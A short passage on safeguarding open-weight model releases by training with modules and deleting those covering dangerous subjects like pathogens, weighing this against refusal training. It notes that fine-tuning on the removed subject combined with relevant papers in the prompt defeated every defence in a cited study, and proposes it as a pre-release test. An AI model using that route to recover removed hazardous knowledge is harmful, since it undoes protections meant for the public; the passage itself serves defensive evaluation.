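For a release like this, a developer could train a model with modules, delete the ones for dangerous subjects and publish the remaining core. This would protect better than refusal training against someone who wants specialised facts about pathogens. It would probably protect much less against cyberattacks, because a model that people want for coding has to keep the ability to read and test code. Before publishing the core, the developer should fine-tune it on the removed subject and test it with relevant papers in the prompt, since that combination defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried.
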